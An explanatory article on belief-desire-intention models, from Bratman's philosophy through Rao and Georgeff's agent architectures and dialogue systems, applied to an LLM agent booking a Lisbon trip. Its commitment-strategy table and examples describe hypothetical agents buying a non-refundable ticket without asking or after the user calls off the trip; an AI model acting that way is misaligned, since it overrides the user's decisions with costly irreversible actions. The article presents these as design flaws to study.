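# Belief-desire-intention (BDI) models and user intent in language-model agents

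## What are beliefs, desires and intentions, and what do they have to do with a user's request?

The belief-desire-intention (BDI) model describes an agent, human or artificial, by what it takes to be true, what it wants, and which plans it has committed to. It began in the 1980s as a philosophical account of how people plan. Computer scientists then adapted it to build software that has to act in a changing world. Researchers now also use it to organise agents that run on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT.

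An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a series of actions, such as searching for a flight and then paying for it. The software around the model, called the harness, stores the agent's state, calls the tools and controls the model's input. People often start an agent with a sentence or two. The agent has to turn this request into a plan of many steps, and the plan may not be what the person meant.

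People tend to leave out whatever seems obvious to them (*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, 2026), so a request can have several reasonable readings even for an assistant that could carry out any of them. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle such gaps. They wrote six versions of each of 48 computer tasks, with the goal, the context or the constraints vague or missing, and ran five language models in four harnesses on these and on the complete originals, for a total of 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, task completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points.

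Huang and colleagues scored every run against the full set of constraints, including those the request no longer mentioned, and nobody answered the agents' questions. The agents could hardly follow constraints they had never seen, so the 73 points measure how far the work strayed from what the person had in mind rather than disobedience. The problem is also easy to miss, because an agent could deliver the right result and still have opened a source that was off limits.

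### Bratman's account of intention

The philosopher Michael Bratman worked out the theory behind the BDI model in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He thought that intentions are more than desires and beliefs, because desires and beliefs alone don't account for what happens when people decide in advance what to do. On the view he opposed, someone who raises an arm to stop a cab wants a cab and believes that raising the arm will get one, and there is no third state of mind to explain.

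A person can want very much to do something without having decided to do it. Malle and Knobe (2001), who studied how ordinary people draw this distinction, use the example of Lisa, who wonders whether a man merely wishes to propose to her or has decided to. Bratman calls intentions "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), meaning attitudes in favour of an action that normally lead the person to do it, or at least try, when the time comes. A desire only inclines a person toward something, and other desires may outweigh it.

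An intention also shapes the thinking that comes before the action. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives the example of a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan leaves open how to get from the hotel to the airport, so he has to work that out. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine because it would leave too early. He then needs to weigh speed and convenience against cost only for the remaining options, a cab and a bus. Such a plan is partial because it fixes the end and some of the steps, and the planner fills in the rest as the day approaches.

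Intentions can do this only if they fit together. An earlier paper, *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984), says they should be "strongly consistent", meaning that it should be possible to carry out all of them in a world where the person's beliefs are true. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. Someone can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but intending to do both while knowing this would be irrational.

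Bratman gives two reasons for deciding in advance what to do. People may not have time to deliberate when the moment comes, and plans let them coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A plan would serve neither purpose if its owner reconsidered it every hour, so the default is to keep it. Someone who comes to believe that the intended action is impossible has to reconsider. But someone who arrives at a theatre and finds the tickets more expensive than expected, though still affordable, has some reason to reconsider and may sensibly not bother, because rethinking takes time and effort and may upset other arrangements. Bratman accepts the odd consequence that it can be reasonable to carry out a plan one would have dropped if one had reconsidered it.

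Philosophers still disagree about whether intentions are distinct from desires and beliefs. Sinhababu's *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* defends the older view that intentions are pairs of desires and beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another dispute, over Bratman's argument that people who stick to their plans do better in the long run. If that benefit gives a person a reason to carry out each particular plan, then even a foolish decision gives them a reason to act on it. Otherwise, the theory seems to imply that people should adopt a habit that sometimes makes them act irrationally. Bratman has since revised his defence, but philosophers still disagree about whether the revision succeeds.

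### From philosophy to software

Bratman, Israel and Pollack applied these ideas to software early, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). A machine needs time to compare its options, and the world may change in the meantime. They therefore sketched a design with separate stores for beliefs, desires and adopted plans, and a quick filter that discards options incompatible with those plans before the machine weighs the rest more slowly. For example, the machine could commit to buying a book and decide later which credit card to use.

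Rao and Georgeff (1995) described beliefs, desires and intentions as the informational, motivational and deliberative states of a system. According to *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues, 1999), a belief may be just the value of a variable or an entry in a database, a goal may be a record of some end state, and an intention may be a running process that the system can interrupt. Keeping these records helps a system recover when a plan fails. A traveller who misses a train can recover because they remember where they were going, whereas conventional software runs each task without any record of its purpose. In the same paper Martha Pollack, one of the designers of the 1988 system, remarks that one can find the three categories useful and still reject Bratman's claim about how intentions focus reasoning.

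A belief is something that an agent or user takes to be true, whether or not it is. A desire is an outcome that someone wants. Desires may conflict, and having one doesn't commit anyone to act. An intention is a plan or goal that someone has committed to. It persists and limits the further plans they consider. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of newer systems, defines the terms in much the same way: beliefs may be partial or inaccurate, and desires need not be consistent, but adopted intentions must be.

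### Whose beliefs, desires and intentions?

Designers can use these terms in two ways that are easy to confuse. Rao and Georgeff use them for the program's own information, its goals and the plans it is carrying out. But a program can also hold a description of what its user believes, wants and has decided to do. That description is one of the program's beliefs, so it can be wrong.

BDI models bear on a user's request at goal adoption, the step at which an agent takes on the user's goal as its own. Suppose a booking agent picks the cheaper of two tickets and its harness stores the line "intention: buy the non-refundable fare". The line correctly records the agent's plan, but twenty steps later the model may misread it as the user's decision and lose track of what the user actually wanted.

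Bratman's case for sticking to plans changes when the plan serves somebody else. A person who goes to the theatre as planned, without reconsidering, saves their own effort and bears the result if the plan was a poor one. An agent that books a flight as planned, without reconsidering, saves computation, but the user bears the result.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive systems, distinguishes having an intention from carrying it out. People who act on their own intentions do both, but when a system acts for a user, the user has the intention and the system carries it out. The review uses *intent*, as distinct from intention, to mean the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the system is to bring about. For example, "the ticket is refundable" is the same condition whether the user merely hopes for it or has decided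 to accept nothing else. The system may weigh the condition against other things, satisfy it in part or set it aside if it comes from a desire, but has to bring it about if it comes from an intention.

### A trip to Lisbon

A user writes to an LLM agent: "Get me to Lisbon for the conference, with a hotel for two nights, at most €600 in total. I would like a refundable ticket." The agent finds a refundable fare at €510, a non-refundable one at €420, and a hotel at €80 a night. Including €160 for the hotel, the trip costs €670 with the refundable ticket, which is over the user's limit, and €580 with the non-refundable one.

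| Item | Most natural sorting | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Reach Lisbon for the conference | User's intention | Would the user still go if the trip cost more? |
| Hotel for two nights | User's intention, as part of the same plan | Would one night do? |
| At most €600 in total | User's intention: a limit they have settled on | Is it a decision, a hope, or a belief about what an employer will pay? |
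| Refundable ticket | User's desire | Is "would like" a mild wish or just good manners? |
| Fares of €510 and €420, hotel at €80 a night | Agent's beliefs | Will the prices still hold at the moment of booking? |
| €600 is enough for all of this | User's belief, unstated and false | Does the user believe it, or did they never check? |

The last row matters because a user who knew the prices and had settled on all four conditions would be like the person who intends both the basketball and the paper. If the user is rational, either at least one of the conditions is only a desire, or the user has a mistaken or missing belief about prices. The agent can conclude this much from Bratman's theory, but not which condition should give way.

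The agent has at least three options, and the right one depends on how the parts of the request are classified. If refundability is a desire and the rest is fixed, the agent should book the €580 trip. If the user insists on a refundable ticket but could manage with a single night, the agent should book the refundable one-night trip, which costs €590 and stays under the limit. If the €600 limit was a rough guess, the €670 trip may be what the user wants.

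Wording helps a little in telling desires from intentions. Malle and Knobe point out that English speakers express desires with verbs like "wish", "hope" and "want", and intentions with "decide", "plan" and "intend". *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test in which agents plan trips for several people, relies on similar clues. Its instructions require the agent to grade a phrase like "absolutely not" as a strong preference, and to replace a traveller's budget once the traveller has agreed to a higher one. The Lisbon request is harder to read, because people say "at most" about budgets they later stretch, and "I would like" even when they have already decided, as when ordering dinner.

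*Trip+* (2026), another test of travel-planning agents, uses a simpler scheme without beliefs or intentions, dividing what a traveller asks for into hard constraints and soft preferences. This may well be enough for checking a finished itinerary, with the €600 as a hard constraint and the refundable ticket as a soft preference. The BDI scheme adds a category for beliefs, so that a wrong idea about prices is not recorded as a preference. It also separates how much a person wants something from whether they have decided on it. The user may care a good deal about a refundable ticket without having decided to insist on one, and may have decided on two nights without caring much about the second.

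The request also leaves out details, such as the departure time or the distance from the hotel to the venue. Ram and colleagues distinguish three reasons a detail might be missing. The user may be happy with any reasonable choice, may have a specific answer in mind, or may form a preference only after seeing the alternatives. These cases look the same to the agent, but it can safely choose and continue only in the first.

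Even the conditions that a traveller does state may be a poor guide to what they would accept. In the task that *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) sets, the agent receives a traveller's stated conditions and has to revise them until they allow the itineraries this traveller would accept and exclude the others. It can ask questions or show the traveller one or two itineraries for feedback. The task assumes that the traveller's preferences are hidden but fixed. However, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning*, interviewed eight travellers and nine professional travel agents, and found that constraints and preferences emerged and changed while people planned. The professionals looked for ambiguities and helped their clients resolve conflicts, whereas the two AI tools that the travellers tried often rushed to an itinerary.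 The sessions with the tools took place in the summer of 2024 and lasted about half an hour per tool, so they are weak evidence about current agents, but the finding about how people plan doesn't depend on the age of the tools.

So the Lisbon user may not yet have decided whether a refundable ticket is worth more than a second night or an extra €70, and may decide only after seeing the prices. An agent that classifies the refundable ticket as a "desire" and buys the cheaper, non-refundable fare has made that decision for them, and it is expensive to reverse.

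## How does a BDI agent choose a plan, and when does it give one up?

The Lisbon agent has prices for two fares and a hotel, and it must choose a combination while those prices may still change. BDI programs handle this with a loop. On each pass, the program takes in new events, works out its options, commits to one, carries out one step and drops any commitments no longer worth pursuing. Most of the theory concerns when to drop a commitment.

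### Why the agent stores its intentions

In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff explain the design with an air traffic system that puts arriving aircraft in order and directs the pilots so that they land on time. The wind may change at any moment, and the system gets wind reports from only some aircraft and places. It needs beliefs because no single reading shows the whole situation, and it needs desires to represent which outcomes matter more.

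A program with only beliefs and desires could choose the best action afresh at every moment, and classical decision theory requires it to choose again whenever the situation changes. This takes too long in air-traffic control, where the aircraft keep moving while the program computes. Conventional software, once started, runs to the end without checking whether the result is still worth having, which is unsafe. Rao and Georgeff instead have the program store its last choice, called the intention, and reconsider it only after a significant change. They assume that the program can immediately detect which changes may be significant, which is plausible for wind speeds and landing times but less so for changes in what a person wants.

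OASIS, the system described in the paper, was running on live radar data in trials at Sydney airport when the paper was written. Up to seventy or eighty agents worked at once, one for each arriving aircraft and a few for shared jobs. The agent in charge of the landing sequence kept to its plan until all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could make its assigned time. A shift in the wind alone did not make it plan a new sequence. The paper shows that the compromise can work at this scale, but not how much it gains over other designs, because it doesn't compare OASIS with any.

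### The control cycle

The loop below follows Rao and Georgeff's, with a separate line for updating beliefs, as in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001).

```
set up beliefs, desires and intentions
repeat
    read the new events
    update the beliefs
    options    := plans the agent could adopt now
    chosen     := the options it decides to adopt
    intentions := intentions + chosen
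    carry out one step of an intention, if one is ready
    drop desires and intentions that have succeeded
    drop desires and intentions that have become impossible
end repeat
```

An event can come from outside the agent, such as a new price, or from inside, such as a subgoal that a plan has just reached. When the agent chooses among options, its existing intentions act as Bratman's filter, since a new plan has to fit with the plans already adopted. The agent then carries out a single step, so it can take in new events before taking another.

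An agent can't run this loop literally, because working out its options by logical proof from everything it believes might never finish. Rao and Georgeff therefore made three simplifications in the systems they built. First, beliefs are plain facts about the present, with no "either-or" or "if-then" statements. Second, the agent takes its plans from a library instead of inventing them. Third, an intention is a stack of plans, with each plan on top of the one it serves. For example, when the agent finishes the plan for booking a hotel, it removes that plan from the stack and returns to the plan for the trip. An agent can have several stacks, and some can wait while others run.

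### Plan libraries and AgentSpeak

A plan library is a stock of ready-made plans, each with the event that triggers it and the conditions under which it applies. Anand Rao designed a programming language, AgentSpeak, around this idea in 1996. An AgentSpeak plan has a trigger, a context after the colon, and a body after the arrow:

```
+!arrange_trip(City)
    :  fare(City, Ticket, Price) & room(City, Rate)
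       & limit(Max) & Price + 2 * Rate <= Max
    <- buy(Ticket);
       !book_hotel(City, 2).
```

A new goal of arranging a trip to some city triggers the plan. Capitalized words are blanks that the agent fills in from its beliefs. The context requires a fare and a room rate that keep the total for a two-night trip within the limit. If the agent finds such a pair, it can buy the ticket and then take up the subgoal of booking the hotel, which triggers another plan in the library.

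This plan has no condition about refunds. A programmer could put a second plan above it with the extra condition `refundable(Ticket)`. Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak, by default takes the first plan whose context holds, so the agent would buy a refundable ticket if one fitted the budget and use the original plan if not. The refundable ticket would then count as a desire and the €600 as a fixed limit, but only because the programmer had ordered the plans that way before the user made a request.

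Plan libraries are easy to extend, because a programmer can add a plan for a special situation without changing the others. Rao and Georgeff report that changing the pilots' tactics in an air combat simulation took less than a day with plans, compared with two months with rules written in FORTRAN. But the agent can only choose plans that someone has written. An aircraft in OASIS might have met its landing time by flying low at full speed, but its library contained only the most fuel-efficient routes. Later designs call a planning algorithm or a language model when the library has no suitable plan.

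Many of these languages also treat a goal as achieved once the agent has completed the body of the plan. If the hotel's website returned a confirmation without reserving a room, the agent would drop the goal even though the user had no room. Other languages store the state the agent is supposed to bring about, so the agent can check for it.

### The Lisbon trip in the cycle

Suppose the library has the two booking plans and a third plan for when there are no prices yet. The third plan searches for prices and then sets the goal again. On the first pass, the agent reads the user's message as an event. It takes on the trip as a goal and records the €600 limit, the two-night stay and the user's preference for a refundable ticket. Neither booking plan applies without prices, so the agent adopts the search plan and sends its query.

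The results arrive as events on a later pass. The agent adds the two fares and the room rate to its beliefs, and the search plan sets the goal again. The refundable trip, at €670, is over the limit, so the context of the first booking plan fails. The non-refundable trip, at €580, is within the limit, so the second plan applies. Both plans specify two nights, so the agent never considers the refundable fare with one night, which would also fit the budget.

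Only one option is left, and the agent adopts it. It now intends to buy the €420 ticket and book the hotel for two nights. It still desires a refundable ticket, but this plan doesn't include one. Before the agent pays, the fare may sell out, a better one may appear, or the user may call off the trip.

### What releases an agent from a goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), gave the first widely used definition of what it takes to stick to a goal. Their logic describes an agent's attitudes with possible worlds, each a complete course that events might take. The agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible. From those it selects some, and its goals are whatever is true in all the worlds it has selected. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out their definition of a persistent goal. In a shorter notation,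 with B for what the agent believes and G for its goals, an outcome p is a persistent goal (PG) under these conditions:

```
PG(p)  ≡  B(¬p)  ∧  G(later p)
          ∧  [ B(p) ∨ B(□¬p) ] before ¬G(later p)
```

In words, the agent believes that p isn't true now and has the goal that p will be true later. It drops this goal only after coming to believe either that p is true or that it never will be (□ means "always from now on"). An intention to act is then a persistent goal to have done the action just after believing that one was about to do it. The belief condition rules out doing it by accident.

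A persistent goal in this sense is very stubborn. If the conference organisers cancel the event, the trip to Lisbon is still possible and hasn't happened yet, so the agent has to go on arranging it. Cohen and Levesque therefore add a relativised form, in which the agent has the goal for a stated reason q:

```
PG(p, q)  ≡  B(¬p)  ∧  G(later p)
             ∧  [ B(p) ∨ B(□¬p) ∨ B(¬q) ] before ¬G(later p)
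```

Now the agent may also stop once it believes that q is false. The reason q can be another of the agent's own goals or something about someone else. In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990), Cohen and Levesque make one agent's intentions depend on its beliefs about another agent's intentions, and derive from this a first account of commitments between agents. For a booking agent, q could be "the user still intends to go".

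An agent has to give up the goal if it believes p is already true or never will be, because its goals can't conflict with what it believes will happen. When q fails, the definition allows the agent to stop but doesn't require it to. An agent that learned of the cancellation and kept booking would still satisfy the definition, so a designer who wants the agent to stop has to add a rule requiring it.

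*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) treats intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal. It puts the rules for dropping an intention into separate axioms, one for each commitment strategy, so a designer can change the strategy without changing what an intention is.

| Strategy | What ends the intention to bring about p | The €420 fare sells out | The user calls off the trip |
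|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | The agent believes p has come about | Keeps trying to buy it | Buys the ticket anyway |
| Single-minded | The same, or the agent no longer believes p is possible | Drops the intention | Buys the ticket anyway |
| Open-minded | The agent believes p has come about, or p is no longer among its goals | Drops the intention | Drops it, if the agent has given up the goal |

An open-minded agent also gives up the sold-out fare, because in this logic an agent can only have goals that it believes it can achieve. The condition in the last cell refers to the agent's own goals, so a user's change of mind has no effect until the program updates those goals. The landing-order agent in OASIS was single-minded, which suited it because the goal of landing the aircraft was unlikely to be dropped.

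Designers can also mix the strategies. Rao and Georgeff describe an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. It would cancel the trip if it dropped the goal, but once it had chosen a flight, it would not look at others while that flight remained available.

A further axiom requires every agent to eventually give up each of its intentions, so that it can't procrastinate forever. A blind agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff prove from these two conditions that a blind agent will eventually believe it has succeeded, even if it is trying to buy a ticket that is no longer on sale. To prove that it actually succeeds, they must also assume that its beliefs are true.

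They also point out that the proof doesn't use the agent's actions. The computer scientist Munindar Singh found the same problem in Cohen and Levesque's theory, as Creel recounts. Singh imagines having the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. One of Cohen and Levesque's theorems implies that Kohl will get there without either of them trying, as long as Singh is never wrong about whether Kohl is there and never comes to believe that it won't happen. Rao and Georgeff partly solve this problem with another theorem, about single-minded agents that do only what they intend and keep their earlier beliefs. An agent can't count on keeping its earlier beliefs when the world is unpredictable.

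### How often to reconsider

If the refundable fare dropped to €430 before the agent paid, the refundable trip would cost €590 and meet every condition the user stated. Under all three strategies, the agent would still intend to buy the €420 ticket, because it hasn't bought it yet, can still buy it and still has the goal of doing so. It would notice the better option only if it stopped to reconsider, which takes time even when nothing has changed.

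In 1991 Kinny and Georgeff tested this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid in which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them before they disappear. In worlds that changed at different speeds, they compared bold agents, which carry out a whole plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They found that commitment to plans paid off. Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, repeated the test in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to watch its fuel and could earn more by matching tiles to holes of the same shape. These agents committed to their goals using the filter from Pollack's 1988 design with Bratman and Israel.

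Pollack tried 14 degrees of commitment at 11 speeds of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agent did better than the least committed one at every speed, though the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest or fastest world. The advantage was small when the world changed slowly, because the agent had time to think about everything. It grew as the world sped up and thinking used up time the agent needed for acting. Beyond a certain speed it shrank again, because an agent that gets to only a few holes loses more by ignoring a good one, and in the fastest world both agents failed at nearly everything.

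Schut and Wooldridge varied planning time and the world's rate of change separately. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 steps at each setting, with planning taking zero, one, two or four time steps. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better than the cautious one up to a rate of change of about 28, on a scale that went to 80, and the cautious agent did better above that. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent's performance fell most, because it planned again after every move. Pollack probably never saw the less committed agent win because reconsidering took her agents time. A fast-changing world is therefore a reason to reconsider often only if reconsidering takes little time.

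They also built an adaptive agent that decides during the run whether to think or act. It should stop to think when that will change its intentions and otherwise carry on, but it can't know this without doing the thinking. It therefore uses an estimate: it carries on if

```
distance to the chosen hole  <  average distance to any square / number of new holes
```

where the number of new holes is its estimate of how many have appeared since it last decided. If the average distance is 10 and the agent estimates that four new holes have appeared, the threshold is 2.5. It goes on walking toward a hole two steps away, but stops to reconsider if its hole is six steps away. With free planning this agent did better than both of the others at every speed. With expensive planning it scored about as well as the bold agent while making far fewer moves.

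Schut and Wooldridge helped the adaptive agent by telling it in advance how often holes appear. Mistakes were also easy to correct, because an agent that heads for the wrong hole can turn around, while one that buys a non-refundable ticket can't get the money back. In the booking case, a sensible rule might be to reconsider just before any step the agent can't undo, however slowly prices are moving, but neither set of experiments tests this rule.

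### Later work on revising intentions

An agent can also monitor the features of the world that its plan depends on and treat a change in one of them as a reason to replan. Schut and Wooldridge describe this method, which comes from Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998). The booking agent could monitor the price of the refundable fare, since that price is why it turned the fare down. Choosing what to monitor is difficult because it depends on the task, and someone has to work it out each time.

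Other researchers have changed the logic. In one approach, the agent ranks its goals by priority and keeps all of them on record, including those it isn't pursuing. It pursues the best set of goals that are consistent with each other and with what it knows. If one of those goals turns out to be impossible, a goal it blocked can become active again. There are two versions of this agent. When the refundable fare drops to €430, the optimising version switches to it if a refundable ticket ranks higher than its current plan, while the committed version stays with the €420 ticket. A user would presumably prefer the optimising version before the agent has paid and the committed version afterwards, when switching means paying twice.

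Creel revises Cohen and Levesque's definition of intention to answer two more of Singh's objections. In the original theory, a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true. An agent that has just performed an action therefore can't intend to repeat it straight away, so a farmer who has just planted alfalfa can't intend to plant it again next season. Creel proposes that agents intend an action for the sake of an expected result, so the farmer intends the next harvest, which doesn't exist yet. Singh also showed that, under the original theory, an agent can't have several intentions at once if it isn't sure which it will complete first. The Lisbon agent is in this position if it sends off the flight and hotel bookings together. Creel adds a weaker kind of intention for an agent that has not yet settled on a precise plan, and tests the revised theory in a small prototype.

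### Side effects the agent foresees

When the agent buys the €420 ticket, it knows that the user will lose the money if the trip is cancelled, but that doesn't mean it intends the loss. *Cohen and Levesque* (1994), an online summary of their theory, lists seven properties that they wanted intentions to have. One is that agents keep track of whether their intentions succeed and tend to try again if they fail. Another is that agents don't have to intend all the side effects they expect. Because agents tend to keep pursuing what they intend, an agent that intended the ticket to be non-refundable would have a reason to turn down the airline's later offer of free cancellation.

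The standard example is a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that this always hurts. The patient should not have to intend the pain. Cohen and Levesque's ordinary goals do not meet this requirement, because the goal worlds are a subset of the worlds that the agent believes possible. If the filling hurts in all the worlds the patient believes possible, it hurts in every goal world, which makes pain one of the patient's goals.

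Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals handle side effects better, because a goal is persistent only if the agent keeps it until it is achieved or impossible. Suppose the patient learns that no dentist will ever be available and gives up on the filling. The patient also stops having pain as a goal, although pain is still possible, so it was never a persistent goal. According to Creel, an agent can have a persistent goal without having its side effects as persistent goals, even side effects that it always expects. Creel adds that this solves the problem in many cases but not perfectly, as Cohen and Levesque admit. Rao and Georgeff are stricter, and say that the theory excludes side effects only if the agent at some point stops expecting them. The definition partly supports both views. Pain is not a persistent goal for the patient who gives up on the filling, but it is for one who goes through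 with it and expects pain throughout, because that patient has pain as a goal until it starts.

Rao and Georgeff avoid the problem for believed side effects. In their logic, each world is a tree with branches for the agent's possible choices. Every world the agent believes possible must have a goal world that is a pruned version of it, but there may also be extra goal worlds that don't correspond to any world the agent believes possible. One extra world in which the filling doesn't hurt is enough to keep pain out of the patient's goals, however firmly the patient expects it. Intentions relate to goals in the same way. The drawback is that some of the agent's goal worlds are worlds it considers impossible.

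Rao and Georgeff's logic is less successful with purely logical consequences. Its agents intend everything that their intentions logically imply, so an agent that intends to buy the ticket also intends to buy the ticket or sink the ferry. It even intends that one plus one be two. Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals don't have this flaw in general, but an agent that has one persistent goal also has every logically equivalent one, so neither theory avoids all unwanted intentions. By 1995 Rao and Georgeff had stopped looking for a single correct logic. They counted twelve BDI systems that differ in how belief, desire and intention worlds relate, and left the choice to the designer.

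An agent can plan for a side effect it doesn't intend. Rao and Georgeff note that a patient who expects pain can bring a painkiller. Similarly, the booking agent can, for example, ask the user about the lost refund before it pays. The logic permits this but doesn't require it, so an agent that bought the ticket without mentioning the refund would be just as rational under that logic.

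## How did earlier dialogue systems reason about what the user believed, wanted and intended?

The BDI control cycle tracks the agent's own plans but has no step for inferring the user's. The Lisbon agent needs such a step to judge how much a lost refund matters. Researchers who built dialogue systems, programs that converse with a user, took up this problem in the 1970s, about ten years before Bratman's book. They treated a remark as a planned action and tried to infer the plan from it.

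### A question as a step in a plan

The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that people do things by speaking. Someone who says "I do" at the altar is getting married, not reporting on a wedding. Planning programs already described actions by their effects and their preconditions, which have to hold before the action. Dialogue researchers described speech in the same way, which lets a program plan a remark as it plans any other action. For example, the precondition for informing someone of a fact is that the speaker believes it, and the intended effect is that the listener comes to believe it too.

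A planner starts from a goal and looks for actions that would achieve it. In 1980 James Allen and Raymond Perrault reversed this process with plan recognition, which starts from something a person has said or done and looks for the plan and goal behind it. *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts*, one of their papers from that year, gives a simple rule for doing this: if the hearer believes that the speaker wants to perform an action, then the speaker plausibly wants its effects. Their program chains such rules together and, because none of them is certain, rates how plausible each conclusion is.

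Perrault and Allen give the example of a customer who asks "Where are the steaks?" and a clerk who replies "How many do you want?" The clerk has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has decided to get them. Perrault and Allen note that this could happen even if the customer had meant to fetch the steaks personally. A helpful hearer can therefore infer the speaker's goal correctly and still take on a step that the speaker didn't ask them to do.

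*Plan recognition and cooperative response* (McEleney, 2006) explains how Allen and Perrault's program chose a helpful answer. The program looked for obstacles, the parts of the user's plan that the system could achieve but the user couldn't. Someone who asks a railway clerk for the time of the Windsor train presumably plans to catch it, and for that they also need to know the platform, so the clerk tells them both. McEleney adds that speakers count on this and may ask only for the time, expecting the clerk to see what else they need. The same reasoning helps when the literal answer is no. If a traveller asks whether the next train stops at Windsor and it doesn't, the clerk can name one that does.

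Perrault and Allen also use plan recognition to explain questions that are really requests, such as "Can you pass the salt?" Gordon and Lakoff's earlier theory used a list of conventions to link the literal forms to the indirect ones. Perrault and Allen object that a list doesn't explain why "I want the salt" works as a request and "Do I want the salt?" doesn't. They argue that a speaker can't learn anything by asking someone else what the speaker wants, so the question isn't a sensible step in any plan. Interpretation also depends on context. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is usually a request for the time, but a parent leaving a child at the station may only be checking that the child knows.

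Perrault and Allen tested the program as a simulated information clerk at a railway station, where it could handle all the examples in the paper. They chose the station because conversations there are short and people come with only a few possible goals. That makes their plans easy to guess, whereas a request to an LLM agent can serve far more goals.

They also treat "want" and "intend" as the same thing throughout. This matters little for a railway clerk, since the traveller makes the final decision. But if an agent buys the ticket itself, what it should buy depends on whether the user only wants a refundable fare or has decided on one.

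### Plans that two parties hold together

Allen and Perrault's clerk guesses at a plan that the traveller alone has made. Blaylock, Allen and Ferguson, in *Managing Communicative Intentions with Collaborative Problem Solving*, call this "master-slave" collaboration, because the user makes all the planning decisions and the system only supplies information. A human travel agent can also help with the planning, for example by telling a client that the budget is too small and suggesting dropping a night.

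In 1990 Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner formalized plans that two parties hold jointly, which they called shared plans. According to McEleney's summary, both parties must believe that the speaker has the intention and that the actions in the plan are the right ones, and each must know that the other believes this. They can then conclude that each intends to do its part.

McEleney thinks these conditions are too strong. Suppose someone asks for milk in their coffee, and the hearer, who believes there is no milk, asks whether cream would be all right. The request was useful, although the two never agreed that the plan would work. Similarly, the Lisbon user apparently believes that €600 will cover everything, and the agent knows it won't. If a shared plan requires agreement about what will work, the user and the agent don't have one yet, which is why they need to talk.

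Allen's group at the University of Rochester looked more closely at the conversation itself. Blaylock and colleagues concede that the theory of shared plans accounts for the parties' intentions and beliefs better than their own model does. But the theory covers how people plan together, not how they collaborate while carrying out a plan, and people often do both at once. Its steps are also too large for a dialogue system, which has to identify the purpose of a single remark. For example, the theory treats a group working out the details of a method as one step, though this can take a long stretch of conversation.

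They treat a remark as an attempt to change a shared record of the problem, which neither party can change alone. They call this activity collaborative problem solving. The parties can adopt an objective, select it for work now, defer it, abandon it, or release it once it has served its purpose. They can also identify, evaluate and modify the options. In the Lisbon case, "Would one night do?" would be a proposal to modify the plan, and "What if my employer paid €700?" would be a proposal to reason temporarily about a different situation. "Leave the hotel for now" would be a proposal to defer the hotel. An agent shouldn't read this as a proposal to abandon it, because a user who defers something still wants it.

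In *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving*, Ferguson and Allen (2005) apply the idea to a user who says "I want to purchase an LCD projector for my class," and distinguish three readings of this request.

| What the user is doing | What it says about the user's state | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a want | The user desires the purchase | "OK" |
| Reporting a goal they are pursuing on their own | The user is committed to the purchase | "Good luck with that" |
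| Proposing a joint goal | The user will commit to the purchase if the system does | "Ok, let's do that" |

This scheme distinguishes desire from intention, and also accounts for whether the user is asking for help at all. The system uses the context and information about the user to choose a reading, and favors the joint-goal reading whenever possible because it is an assistant. That preference could cause problems if the user was only thinking aloud. Before the system commits to a proposal, a separate component, the task manager, evaluates whether the proposal makes sense. If a user asks for a projector at nine in the morning and again at five, the system may need to check whether they want two or have forgotten the first request.

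The two parties settle the details in the same way. To agree on a budget, the system first checks whether they already have one. If not, it reports a figure it has already committed to. If it has no such figure, it proposes one it prefers or, failing that, checks one it thinks the user prefers. If it has none of these, it asks. When the user answers "Fifteen hundred dollars", the system treats this as a proposal, which becomes the budget only once the system accepts it. Under this model, "at most €600" would also be a proposal, and the agent could reply that no refundable fare with two nights fits that limit.

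Galescu, Teng and colleagues (2018) built Cogent, a general-purpose shell for dialogue systems based on the collaborative problem-solving model. Lucian Galescu then worked with Philip Cohen, co-author of the theory of persistent goals, on a system called Eva. They write that Cogent has no deep model of what the user believes and can't answer questions like "why do you ask?" They designed Eva to model the user's beliefs in depth and to answer such questions.

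### Eva books a vaccination

*Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) describes a talking avatar that helps people complete tasks. Eva stores its own beliefs, goals and intentions, and those it attributes to the user, as logical formulas. A language model, XLM-RoBERTa, translates the user's words into such formulas, but a logic program does the reasoning. Cohen and Galescu later revised the work with Maayan Shvo as *An Explainable Collaborative Dialogue System using a Theory of Mind* (2024), and the journal version, *A framework for building explainable collaborative multimodal dialogue systems using a theory of mind*, appeared in December 2025.

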